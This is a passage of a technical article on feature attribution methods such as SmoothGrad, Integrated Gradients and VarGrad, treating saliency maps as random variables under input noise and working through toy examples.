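# Feature attributions as random variables under input noise

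## From one saliency map to a distribution of maps

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, which people interpret as how much the feature mattered to the prediction. The features might be age and blood pressure for a model that uses medical records. For an image classifier, they are pixels, and the attribution can be shown as a saliency map, a picture with one value per pixel. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, represents the model as a function f that turns an input x of d numbers into one output number, and the attribution as a list of d numbers that depends on both f and x.

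Many attribution methods randomly alter the input many times, compute an attribution for each altered copy, and report the average or another summary. The attribution of a randomly altered copy is a random variable, whose distribution has a mean, a spread, and sometimes an unusual shape. The map shown to the user is one summary of that distribution. A single heatmap does not show which distribution it came from or how closely the computation approximated the summary.

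### The gradient map and its grain

The simplest attribution for a neural network is the gradient. An image classifier computes a score for each class, such as "gazelle". The partial derivative of one class's score with respect to one pixel is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel alone got very slightly brighter. The partial derivatives for all the pixels make up the gradient saliency map for that class.

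The definition is simple, but the maps tend to look noisy, with bright pixels scattered across the image that match the object only roughly. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) considers two explanations. The scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision, or the derivative may fluctuate at scales too small to be meaningful. To illustrate the second, the paper adds one draw of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to an image, then moves in a straight line from the original to the noisy copy. A person cannot tell the two ends apart, and the network classifies every image along the way correctly. Yet the partial derivatives for a single pixel, as a fraction of the largest entry in the gradient, change a great deal. This demonstration covers only one image and one pixel, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

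Many image networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z). A network of such units is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space splits into many regions and the network is a linear function with a constant gradient inside each one. At a border between regions, some unit switches on or off and the gradient changes abruptly. Take the function f(x1, x2) = max(0, x2) + 4 max(0, x1 − 0.5). At the point (0.51, 0.50), the output is 0.54 and the gradient is (4, 1), so the first feature looks four times as important as the second. At (0.49, 0.50), the output is only 0.04 lower, but the gradient is (0, 1), so the first feature seems not to matter. A deep network has far more borders than this function, and an imperceptible change to the input may well cross many of them.

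Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tested the ReLU's role. They trained networks that differed only in the sharpness of the ReLU's kink at zero, which they rounded off by blurring the function with a Gaussian. They then measured how much fine spatial detail the gradient maps contained, using ten random seeds per dataset on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette at two image sizes. Sharper kinks gave grainier maps on average, so at least some of the grain belongs to the function that the network computes. "Noise" is a slightly unfortunate word for this grain, because computing the gradient twice for the same image and network gives the same map.

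### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues proposed to average the fluctuations away. Their method, SmoothGrad, makes n copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel of every copy, computes the gradient map of each copy, and takes the mean:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [∇f(x + ε₁) + … + ∇f(x + εₙ)], with each ε drawn from N(0, σ²).

Here ∇f is the gradient of f, and the noise scale σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The user chooses σ and n. Smilkov and colleagues recommend setting σ to 10 to 20 percent of the difference between the largest and smallest pixel values, or 0.1 to 0.2 if the values run from 0 to 1. They saw little change in the maps beyond n = 50 copies.

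Both recommendations, and the claim that the method works, are based on looking at pictures, mostly maps for ImageNet photographs and an Inception v3 network. There was no ground truth to score a map against, so they inspected 200 randomly chosen images and judged whether the highlights fell on the object. They also say that the best noise level depends on the input. The maps they show were processed slightly beyond what the formula specifies. For ImageNet, they found absolute values clearer than signed ones, and they capped the largest values at about the 99th percentile because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

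Gaussian noise can also push pixels outside their valid range. If a pixel has brightness 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.2, its brightness is negative in 31 percent of the noisy copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats the effect of such out-of-range samples as an "inherent noise" of SmoothGrad, separate from the noise in the original gradient, and reports a proportion as high as 12.62 percent.

### A distribution, an explainer and a summary

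SmoothGrad is one member of a family of explanation methods. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) describe an explanation method by three components. The perturbation distribution is the probability distribution of the altered copies of the input. The explainer is the operation applied to each copy, usually the gradient or an approximation of it, such as a finite difference (the change in output divided by the change in input). The summary statistic is the quantity the method reports from the explainer's outputs. They use the mean of the outputs or the mean of their squares, but a method could also report a variance or a median.

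Four well-known methods look like this under the scheme:

| Method | Perturbation distribution | Explainer | Summary statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | All probability on x itself | Gradient | Mean (of a single value) |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian around x, standard deviation σ | Gradient | Mean |
| Integrated Gradients | Uniform on the straight line from a baseline input s to x | Gradient times (x − s) | Mean |
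| Random masking (RISE) | x with a random set of patches set to zero | Score of the masked copy, counted towards the patches left visible | Mean |

Integrated Gradients divides the difference between f(x) and f(s) among the features, where the baseline s is a reference input, often an all-black image. RISE, in the last row, never computes a gradient, but Mehrpanah and colleagues show that its explainer amounts to a scaled finite difference plus a constant.

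A method's entries in these columns matter. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey's diagnosis is that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they list the perturbation distribution as one of five choices that a study should report. They treat the path of Integrated Gradients as a separate choice, whereas in the scheme above it is a distribution on a line.

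*Explaining by Removing*, by Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), is a forerunner of this scheme and also has three parts: how a method removes features from the model, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence. For example, a method can remove a patient's age by setting it to zero or by averaging the prediction over the ages of other patients. The behaviour might be the predicted probability or the model's loss. The summary might be the change in output when only age is removed, or the Shapley value, a weighted average of a feature's contribution over all possible sets of the other features. Covert and colleagues described 26 existing methods in terms of these three choices and built more than 60 new ones by combining the choices in new ways.

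Both schemes have three slots, ending in a "summary", but they classify methods somewhat differently. For example, occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the score changes. Covert and colleagues treat RISE and occlusion as having the same removal (hidden pixels become zero) and behaviour (the prediction) but different summaries. Mehrpanah and colleagues place the difference in the perturbation distribution, because RISE hides each patch independently at random while occlusion hides a single patch. Their later scheme also has no separate slot for model behaviour, which is easy to overlook because it is included in f. Smilkov and colleagues differentiate the score of a class, while Mehrpanah and colleagues differentiate the logarithm of its predicted probability, which has a different gradient.

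The bigger gap is gradient methods, which Covert and colleagues describe as using infinitesimal perturbations and leave out of the 26. SmoothGrad would have trouble qualifying anyway, because removal in their strict sense requires a function that no longer depends on the removed feature's value, and a pixel with some Gaussian noise added still carries much of its old value. They note that blurring an image fails the same requirement, although they include methods that blur. Mehrpanah and colleagues also allow perturbations that remove nothing, which makes it possible to treat SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and masking as expectations of one kind of object.

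### The random attribution

That object deserves a symbol. Write ε for the noise. The random attribution is

A = explainer(f, x + ε).

The network and the input stay fixed, and the explainer is an ordinary deterministic calculation, so all the randomness in A comes from ε. The probability that A takes a certain value is the probability of drawing noise that leads to that value. For an image, A has one entry per pixel, and the entries generally depend on each other, because a unit deep in the network that switches on changes the derivatives of many pixels together. The mean of A is the estimand of SmoothGrad, the exact quantity that the average over n copies approximates. (It is also, under mild conditions, the gradient of a smoothed version of the model.)

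A single unit with one input feature shows what such a distribution can look like. Let f(x) = max(0, x), with x = 0.1 and σ = 0.2. The plain gradient at x is 1. For a noisy copy, the gradient is 1 if x + ε is positive and 0 if it is negative. x + ε is positive when ε exceeds −0.1, which is half a standard deviation below the mean of the Gaussian noise, so this happens with probability 0.69. A is therefore 1 with probability 0.69 and 0 otherwise, and its mean is 0.69.

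Each copy has a gradient of either 0 or 1, and 0.69 is the proportion of copies that land where the unit is on. This proportion depends on the noise as much as on the model. It would be 0.98 with σ = 0.05 and 0.54 with σ = 1. Suppose that x is the brightness of a pixel and cannot fall below zero. Then every zero in the distribution of A comes from an impossible input, because the gradient is 1 for all inputs above zero. The drop from 1 to 0.69 is therefore due entirely to impossible images, which is the most extreme case of the caveat in *AdaptGrad*.

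We can apply Integrated Gradients to the same example with a baseline of −0.3. The line from the baseline to the input is 0.4 long, and the unit is on along the last quarter of it. The explainer multiplies the gradient by 0.4, so at a uniformly random point on the line, A is 0.4 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.1, which equals f(0.1) − f(−0.3). The distribution is just a way of writing this average, since in practice one would take evenly spaced steps along the line instead of drawing random points.

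### Three places for randomness to come from

Two saliency maps of the same image can differ for several reasons, and it is easy to blame the wrong one.

The input noise is a deliberate part of the definition of A. The noise and the network together determine the value 0.69 in the ReLU example, so computing the mean exactly would give 0.69 every time.

The average of A over 50 copies varies from run to run. Its standard deviation in this example is about 0.065, so one run could easily give 0.64 and another 0.74. This variation comes from the finite number of samples, and drawing more can make it as small as needed. Mehrpanah and colleagues drew copies until their estimates changed by no more than 0.005, which took about 256 copies per image on average. Drawing more copies does not shrink the spread of A itself. Even after a million draws, A is still 1 for about 69 percent of the copies and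 0 for the rest.

Training is another source of randomness, because a network starts from random weights and retraining it from different ones changes f. Suppose that the unit in the second network switches on at 0.05 instead of 0. The exact mean of A at x = 0.1 is then 0.60 instead of 0.69, and taking more draws won't remove the difference. Something similar appeared in the ten-seed experiment on ReLU sharpness, where the graininess of the maps varied between networks with identical settings. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues believe that weight initialisation caused the variation, but they did not isolate its effect. One can also add noise to the weights of a trained network. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) considers two such methods alongside SmoothGrad, namely NoiseGrad and FusionGrad, which combines NoiseGrad with SmoothGrad. But slightly perturbed weights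 stay close to one solution, and retraining may lead to a quite different one, so the spread under NoiseGrad is not obviously a good estimate of the spread under retraining.

### What the noise stands for

Smilkov and colleagues add noise to the input to compute a local average of the gradient. With one feature, they could average over a grid of points. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and a grid with only two points per number would have 2^150,528 points, so they approximate the average with random draws. On this reading, σ is the width of the neighbourhood they average over, not a measure of uncertainty about the photograph, so no fact about the camera could make one value correct and another wrong.

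In other settings the input really is uncertain, as with a blood pressure or sensor reading that has some error. For a similar reason, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh et al., 2019) replaces the fixed baseline of other methods with a Gaussian one, to allow for noise in the input or the baseline. When the input is uncertain, σ should be measured, and the spread of A is a finding in its own right. In the ReLU example, a reading of 0.1 from an instrument with an error of 0.2 gives a 31 percent chance that the unit is off at the true value. This figure assumes that the true value follows a Gaussian centred on the reading, which holds only if we had no earlier information about that value; if we knew it could not be negative, for example, the chance would be zero.

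The code is the same under both readings, so it is especially important to state which one applies. If someone chose σ because the picture looked good, it does not describe an instrument's noise, and the spread it produces is not an error bar on the explanation.

### Faithfulness and stability

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it agrees with what the model does, and stable to the extent that a small change of the input changes it little. Both words need a measure and a set of inputs before they mean anything definite. Yeh and colleagues supply one measure for each. Take an attribution φ and a random change I, and subtract I from the input. The attribution predicts that the output will fall by I·φ, the sum over the features of each change times its attribution. The infidelity is the expected squared error of that prediction:

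infidelity = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

They measure stability by max-sensitivity, the greatest distance between the attribution at x and the attribution at any input within a radius r of x. Low values are good for both measures.

The ReLU example at x = 0.1 shows how the measures can give different results. The table compares the gradient, the exact SmoothGrad mean with σ = 0.2, and a useless explainer that returns −1 for every input. For simplicity, I is a fixed step, either small or large.

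| Attribution | Value at 0.1 | Squared error, I = 0.05 | Squared error, I = 0.5 | Max-sensitivity, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad mean | 0.69 | 0.0002 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Constant | −1 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0 |

The constant is perfectly stable but has the wrong sign. Yeh and colleagues note that an uninformative constant explanation always minimises sensitivity, so stability cannot imply faithfulness. Faithfulness does not imply stability either. The gradient jumps from 1 to 0 within the radius, even though it predicts the effect of the small step without error. Yeh and colleagues also prove that the explanation with the least infidelity approaches the gradient as changes to single features shrink towards zero.

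The gradient is better for the small step, but SmoothGrad is better for the large one, which carries the input past the kink. So it makes little sense to call either method more faithful without specifying the perturbation.

None of this would arise for a linear model, because its gradient is the same everywhere and predicts every change in output exactly. But where a model's behavior changes abruptly, an explanation that tracks it closely must too. In the two-feature example, the gradient was (4, 1) on one side of the border and (0, 1) on the other, and it was correct on both sides for small enough steps.

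## What the average over noise computes

SmoothGrad estimates the mean of the random attribution A. Write m for that mean:

m(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²) independently for each feature.

For the single ReLU unit at x = 0.1, m was 0.69, the proportion of noisy copies in which the unit is on. A deep network has too many units for that proportion to mean much, but its m is still exactly the ordinary gradient of a different function, and also the slope of the best linear fit to the model's outputs around x.

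### The gradient of a smoothed model

The different function is the smoothed model f_σ, whose value at x is the average output of f over noisy copies of x:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)].

To find its slope along feature i, move x by a small amount h in that direction, written h eᵢ, and divide the change in output by h:

[f_σ(x + h eᵢ) − f_σ(x)] / h = E[(f(x + h eᵢ + ε) − f(x + ε)) / h].

The right-hand side uses the same noise for both terms, which is allowed because a difference of averages is the average of the differences. Now let h shrink to zero. The left-hand side becomes the partial derivative of f_σ at x, and the quotient inside the expectation becomes the partial derivative of f at x + ε. If the limit can pass inside the expectation, the result is the smoothed-model identity:

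∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)] = m(x).

Two conditions are enough to let the limit through. The gradient of f must exist at x + ε with probability 1, and the quotients must all stay below some fixed size L. A ReLU network meets both. Its kinks lie on thin surfaces that Gaussian noise hits with probability zero, and a continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces has a steepest piece, which supplies L. (The bound can even grow with the distance from x, provided that it grows more slowly than the Gaussian density falls.)

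*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* derives the same identity using convolution, which blurs one function with another, and treats SmoothGrad as a random-sampling estimate of the blurred model's gradient. Its definition of an admissible blur requires a function that is zero outside a bounded region, but the paper applies it to the Gaussian, which is positive everywhere. This error does not affect the identity, because the derivation above does not require a bounded region.

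For the single unit, f_σ is a curve whose slope rises gradually from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right. At x = 0.1 with σ = 0.2, its value is 0.140, compared with 0.1 for the original unit, and its slope is 0.69. SmoothGrad therefore gives the correct gradient for f_σ, which is not quite the model that made the prediction.

### The two-sine model

A second example has no kinks, which makes it easier to see how the noise treats different features:

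f(x1, x2) = sin(x1) + 0.2 sin(10 x2), explained at the origin.

The first feature can move the output by up to 1 in either direction, and the second by up to 0.2. Their frequencies are 1 and 10, where frequency is how fast the output oscillates as a feature's value changes, in radians per unit. The plain gradient at the origin is (1, 2), because its second entry is 0.2 × 10. By that measure, the second feature matters twice as much as the first.

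Averaging a sine wave over Gaussian noise leaves a sine wave of the same frequency and smaller height. To see this, expand sin(kx + kε) into sin(kx) cos(kε) + cos(kx) sin(kε). The average of sin(kε) is zero by symmetry, and the average of cos(kε) is e^(−k²σ²/2). The smoothed model is therefore

f_σ(x1, x2) = e^(−σ²/2) sin(x1) + 0.2 e^(−50σ²) sin(10 x2).

With σ = 0.2, the first factor is 0.98 and the second is 0.135. The mean gradient at the origin is therefore (0.98, 0.27), which reverses the ranking of the two features. The original ranking is correct for f, and the reversed ranking is correct for f_σ, where the fast ripple has almost disappeared.

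### The same vector from outputs alone

One can also compute m without any gradients. Write y for the noisy copy x + ε and p for the Gaussian density, so that the smoothed model is an integral:

f_σ(x) = ∫ f(y) p(y − x) dy.

In this form x appears only inside the density, so differentiating with respect to x leaves f alone. The derivative of p(y − x) is p(y − x) (y − x)/σ², and since y − x is the noise,

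∇f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε) ε] / σ².

This is Stein's identity. The right-hand side multiplies each noise vector by the output it produced and averages the products. If high outputs tend to occur with positive noise in feature i, entry i is positive. Since the noise averages to zero, subtracting a constant such as f(x) from every output does not change the result.

In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) prove this version for any f whose squared output has a finite mean under the noise. They study guarantees on the predictions of smoothed models, but the lemma also applies directly to saliency maps. It lets us estimate m from a model's outputs alone, although usually with a larger sampling error.

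Their condition does not involve the gradient of f, so it covers functions for which averaging gradients fails. One example is a step function that outputs 0 below x = 0 and 1 above it, like a single split in a decision tree. Its gradient is 0 everywhere except at the jump, which noisy inputs land on with probability zero, so the mean gradient is 0 at every x. The smoothed step is a gradual ramp, however, and at x = 0.1 with σ = 0.2 its slope is 1.76, which Stein's identity gives correctly. The first derivation fails here because the difference quotient across the jump is 1/h, which no fixed L can bound. For a model with jumps, the average gradient and the gradient of the average are therefore different explanations, and the average gradient misses the effect of the jumps.

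### The best linear fit

Suppose that we ignore gradients altogether and fit a straight-line approximation to the outputs around x. Choose an intercept b and a list of slopes w to minimise

E[(f(x + ε) − b − w·ε)²].

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[f(x + ε)] = f_σ(x), again because the noise averages to zero. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

E[f(x + ε) ε] = E[ε εᵀ] w = σ² w,

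because the noise entries are independent, each with variance σ². Dividing by σ² and applying Stein's identity gives w = m. The best linear fit to f under the noise is thus f_σ(x) + m·ε, which is the tangent plane of the smoothed model at x.

LIME is a popular method that doesn't use gradients. Roughly, it draws altered copies of an input, records the model's outputs, fits a simple model to them, and reports the fitted weights as the explanation. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that their version, Continuous LIME (C-LIME), has the same expected output as SmoothGrad when both use the same Gaussian. The proof is the pair of calculations above. It also covers correlated noise with a covariance matrix Σ, for which both methods give Σ⁻¹ times the covariance between the noisy input and the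 output.

They compared the two methods on simulated data with two features, on Polish bankruptcy records and on online shopping sessions, using small neural networks and noise with σ = 1. The average distance between the two explanations over the test inputs fell as the number of copies grew, and it was small at about 100 copies. They had scaled the real features to a standard deviation of 1, so the noise was as wide as the data and the fits were hardly local. The theorem holds for every σ, so the experiment still tests how quickly the two methods converge, but it doesn't test whether either one explains the models well.

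C-LIME also simplifies LIME. It omits the standard implementation's sorting of feature values into bins, and the general method's weighting of copies by distance from x and penalty on complicated explanations. Gaussian distance weights would only shrink the effective σ, but a penalty would change the answer. With a penalty of λ times the sum of the explanation's absolute weights, the fit sets every entry of m smaller in magnitude than λ/(2σ²) to zero and moves the others towards zero by that amount. The theorem also has to exclude functions with jumps, although its wording does not. Agarwal and colleagues require only that the partial derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite average size. The step function meets both conditions, but at x = 0.1 SmoothGrad gives 0 and C-LIME gives 1.76. Their experiments could not have shown this difference because their networks have no jumps,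 but a test on a decision tree would.

The best linear fit to f can still be poor. Zhang and Frank prove that the variance of the output under the noise is at least σ² times the sum of the squared entries of m, with equality only when f is linear plus a constant. This lower bound is the variance that the linear fit accounts for. It is 86 percent of the total for the ReLU unit at σ = 0.2 and 71 percent for the two-sine model. The shortfall in the two-sine model is almost entirely due to the second feature, because the fit captures practically all the variance from the slow sine but only 15 percent of the variance from the fast one. The size of the shortfall cannot be determined from m alone, and what it implies for faithfulness is a separate question.

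### Infidelity and the attribution that minimises it

Infidelity is also the error of a linear prediction: Yeh and colleagues take the expected squared difference between I·φ and the actual fall in output, f(x) − f(x − I). They leave the distribution of I to the user, who is supposed to pick changes that mean something in the application. Once that distribution is fixed, finding the best φ is another least-squares problem. Setting the derivative with respect to φ to zero gives

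φ* = E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))],

provided that the matrix E[I Iᵀ] has an inverse.

Let I be Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so the matrix is σ² times the identity. The term E[I f(x)] is zero because f(x) is constant and I has mean zero, which leaves φ* = −E[I f(x − I)]/σ². Let ε = −I, which has the same distribution as I. Then φ* = E[ε f(x + ε)]/σ², which equals m by Stein's identity. SmoothGrad therefore has the lowest infidelity of any attribution when infidelity is measured with the same noise that SmoothGrad uses.

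Yeh and colleagues write the minimiser as a weighted average of Integrated Gradients between x − I and x, and call this "reminiscent of SmoothGrad". When the changes I are zero-mean Gaussian, the minimiser is exactly SmoothGrad.

Infidelity differs from the linear fit only in its intercept, which is fixed at the model's output f(x) instead of being fitted. With zero-mean noise, this leaves the best slopes unchanged and adds (f_σ(x) − f(x))² to the error. The numbers for σ = 0.2 are as follows.

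| Model | Infidelity of the gradient | Infidelity of the SmoothGrad mean |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU unit at 0.1 | 0.0084 | 0.0046 |
| Two-sine model at the origin | 0.137 | 0.017 |

The advantage depends on matching the two distributions. In one experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues took I to be the difference between the image and a baseline with Gaussian noise added. This I is centred on the difference between image and baseline rather than on zero, so SmoothGrad is no longer optimal. It still reduced the gradient's infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84, but the attribution that minimises infidelity for those changes scored 0.51. If a benchmark scores SmoothGrad by Gaussian infidelity at SmoothGrad's own σ, SmoothGrad will win whatever the model, so such a result deserves some suspicion.

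### An expansion in powers of sigma

For small noise it is natural to ask how far m is from the plain gradient. If f has enough derivatives, a Taylor expansion answers this. Expand the partial derivative ∂ᵢf around x:

∂ᵢf(x + ε) = ∂ᵢf(x) + Σⱼ εⱼ ∂ⱼ∂ᵢf(x) + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ εⱼ εₖ ∂ⱼ∂ₖ∂ᵢf(x) + …

Then average over the noise. The second term vanishes because each εⱼ has mean zero. In the third, the products of different noise entries average to zero and the squares average to σ². The same bookkeeping at higher orders gives

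m(x) = ∇f(x) + (σ²/2) Δ∇f(x) + (σ⁴/8) Δ²∇f(x) + …

Here Δ is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each feature, applied separately to each entry of the gradient. To a first approximation, SmoothGrad is the gradient plus half σ² times the gradient's Laplacian. The correction is negative where a partial derivative peaks and positive where it is in a trough, as one would expect from averaging.

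*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (Seo, Choe and colleagues, 2018) derives the series to any order and bounds the remainder. It assumes that f has continuous derivatives up to the required order on a ball that contains x and all the noisy copies.

The two-sine model satisfies that assumption, and its series converges for every σ. At σ = 0.2 the convergence is of very uneven quality:

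| Highest power of σ kept | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain gradient) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| σ² | 0.98 | −2.00 |
| σ⁴ | 0.98 | 2.00 |
| σ⁶ | 0.98 | −0.67 |
| σ⁸ | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Exact mean | 0.98 | 0.27 |

The first correction is enough for the slow feature, but it gives the wrong sign for the fast one, whose sum does not settle at 0.27 until the σ¹⁶ term. The number of terms needed depends on frequency times σ, which is 0.2 for the slow feature and 2 for the fast one. Noise is "small" only if σ is small compared with the distance over which the gradient changes, and that distance can differ between features in the same model.

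The series does worse on the ReLU unit. Near x = 0.1 the function is a straight line, so its second and higher derivatives are zero there. Every correction term is therefore zero, and the series gives m = 1 for any σ. The true mean at σ = 0.2 is 0.69. The missing 0.31 is the probability that the noise carries the input past the kink, which the series leaves out because derivatives at x depend only on the function near x.

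Seo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most modern networks are only piecewise differentiable, but note that networks can approximate any smooth function. This does not make the expansion work for the ReLU. Suppose we smooth the kink by averaging the unit over separate Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ = 0.01. The smoothed unit is almost indistinguishable from the original, but its series converges only when σ is smaller than τ. At σ = 0.2, its mean gradient at x = 0.1 is still 0.69, yet the first correction is smaller than 10⁻¹⁸ in magnitude and later terms eventually grow without limit. A deep ReLU network has kinks throughout its input space, and noise at the levels Smilkov and colleagues recommend probably crosses many of them, so for such networks the expansion is better treated as an aid to intuition than as a method of calculation.

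### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

Seo and colleagues conclude from their series that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth". This contradicts Smilkov and colleagues, who described SmoothGrad as smoothing the gradient "with a Gaussian kernel", meaning a local average with Gaussian weights. Seo and colleagues argue that if this description were right, the series should contain a term that corresponds to smoothing the saliency map. They find only the saliency map itself plus higher-order derivatives multiplied by powers of σ.

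The conclusion does not follow. With enough copies, SmoothGrad smooths the gradient because it approximates E[∇f(x + ε)], which is by definition a Gaussian-weighted local average of the gradient. The series expands that same average, and its corrections together produce the smoothing, so it has no separate smoothing term. In the table above, the corrections for the second feature add up to −1.73 and reduce its value from 2 to 0.27, which matches the factor e⁻². The series for e⁻², 1 − 2 + 2 − 4/3 + …, likewise has a small sum that no single term accounts for.

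For example, the gradient of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, but its mean gradient under input noise rises continuously from 0 to 1 and has derivatives of every order. For any ReLU network, f_σ also has derivatives of every order, however jagged the original gradient is.

Seo and colleagues do have a point if "smooth" refers to how the picture looks. The average runs over inputs, and at no stage does it mix the entries of neighbouring pixels. A map can change very smoothly as the input changes and still look speckled. So the identity establishes what SmoothGrad computes but does not explain why people find its maps cleaner, and Smilkov and colleagues themselves allowed that the sharper pictures might have some other cause, such as noise affecting different textures differently. Seo and colleagues conjecture that higher-order derivatives carry information that makes for good explanations.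 They could not test this, because computing the terms of their series for a real network is intractable. (They make a parallel claim about VarGrad, which concerns the variance and not the mean.)

### Averages along a line

Integrated Gradients averages gradients too, but over a line from a baseline s to the input instead of a cloud around the input. With U uniform between 0 and 1, the attribution of feature i is

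IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − sᵢ) E[∂ᵢf(s + U(x − s))].

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives this definition and suggests an all-zero embedding (the list of numbers that stands for a word) as the baseline for text models. The main advantage it claims is completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(s). It says that for most networks one can choose a baseline with an output near zero, so that the attributions add up to approximately the prediction itself.

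To prove that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(s), let g(t) = f(s + t(x − s)) be the model's output a fraction t of the way from s to x. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum over features of (xᵢ − sᵢ) ∂ᵢf, so the attributions add up to the average slope of g between 0 and 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, that average slope is g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(s).

The argument works for any route from s to x, although different routes can divide the total differently. For example, if f(x1, x2) = x1 × x2, s = (0, 0) and x = (1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. The straight line gives each feature 0.5. A route that first raises x1 to 1 and then raises x2 gives 0 to x1 and 1 to x2, because x1 has no effect while x2 is zero.

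SmoothGrad gives (1, 1) for this function at this input, whatever the value of σ. Its entries are slopes, in units of output per unit of input, so there is no natural value for their sum to equal. Multiplying them by x − s fixes the units but gives a total of 2, twice the actual change. The plain gradient gives the same total, so the noise doesn't cause the discrepancy. Completeness requires the average slope along a path from s to x, whereas SmoothGrad averages the slope around x. These averages are equal for a linear model, but otherwise only by coincidence.

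Completeness guarantees that if x and s differ in one feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. SmoothGrad lacks completeness, so it can assign zero to a feature that affects the output. For example, for f(x) = x² at x = 0, its mean is 0 for every σ, although moving to x = 1 changes the output.

Averaging gradients along a line can fail where averaging over Gaussian noise does not. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that path methods are well defined when the gradient exists and is continuous, a condition that ReLU and max functions can violate. Crossing a kink at one point is harmless, but a line can also run along one. For f(x1, x2) = max(x1, x2), the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on the kink, so the gradient exists nowhere on it. Gaussian noise moves the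 input off the kink with probability 1, so SmoothGrad still gives (0.5, 0.5) at (1, 1).

Integrated Gradients depends heavily on the baseline s, so a common extension, expected gradients, draws the baseline at random and averages the results. Sarpong and Commey list the training data among the usual sources of baselines. Each baseline S gives attributions that add up to f(x) − f(S), so the averaged attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(S)], the difference between the prediction for x and the average prediction over the baselines. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) adopts this property as the form of completeness for a random baseline.

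Expected gradients differs from SmoothGrad even when its baselines come from a Gaussian around x. Its attributions then add up to f(x) − f_σ(x), which for the ReLU unit at 0.1 is 0.1 − 0.140, or −0.04. SmoothGrad gives 0.69 with the same noise. The results differ because expected gradients includes the factor x − S, which turns a slope into a change in output. The single feature gets a negative attribution because noisy baselines can raise the unit's output far above 0.1 but can't bring it below zero, so their average output is higher than 0.1.

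The two kinds of average can be combined. Smilkov and colleagues averaged the Integrated Gradients maps of noisy copies of the input and judged by eye that the result was more coherent. With a fixed baseline s, each noisy copy's attributions add up to f(x + ε) − f(s), so the averaged map adds up to f_σ(x) − f(s). For the ReLU unit and a baseline of −0.3, this total is 0.140, whereas the model's output changes by 0.1 between the baseline and the input.

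## Squares, variances, medians and other summaries

Averaging gradients lets positive and negative slopes cancel. For example, f(x1, x2) = x1 × x2 has the gradient (x2, x1), so a noisy copy of the origin has the gradient (ε₂, ε₁). The mean of this gradient is (0, 0) at every σ, so SmoothGrad gives a blank map at the origin. The features still affect the output, which is ε₁ε₂ for a noisy copy. Its standard deviation is σ², but would be zero if either feature stayed at zero.

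Zero is correct as a slope. The smoothed model is the same product, and the origin is a saddle point, where the surface is flat but rises in some directions and falls in others. Mehrpanah and colleagues give a general reason why the mean gradient misses such behaviour. The model's response to the noise is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when ε does, and an even part, which doesn't. The even part has opposite slopes at ε and −ε, so its mean gradient is zero under any noise symmetric about x. The product is entirely even, since (−ε₁)(−ε₂) = ε₁ε₂. Mehrpanah and colleagues regard the loss of the even part as a problem because they think an attribution should reflect a feature's total contribution. They also favour squared gradients for reasons to do with frequency.

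### Mean squares, variances and absolute values

SmoothGrad-Squared squares each partial derivative before averaging, so nothing can cancel. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as an unpublished variant of SmoothGrad, although it was the default in SmoothGrad's open-source code. VarGrad, which Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, reports the variance of each partial derivative. A further version averages absolute values. Write Aᵢ for the partial derivative ∂ᵢf(x + ε) and mᵢ for its mean. Then

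- SmoothGrad-Squared: qᵢ = E[Aᵢ²]
- VarGrad: vᵢ = E[(Aᵢ − mᵢ)²]
- Mean absolute gradient: aᵢ = E[|Aᵢ|]

The mean square is the variance plus the squared mean, qᵢ = vᵢ + mᵢ², which follows from expanding the square in the definition of vᵢ. The values for the running examples with σ = 0.2 are below.

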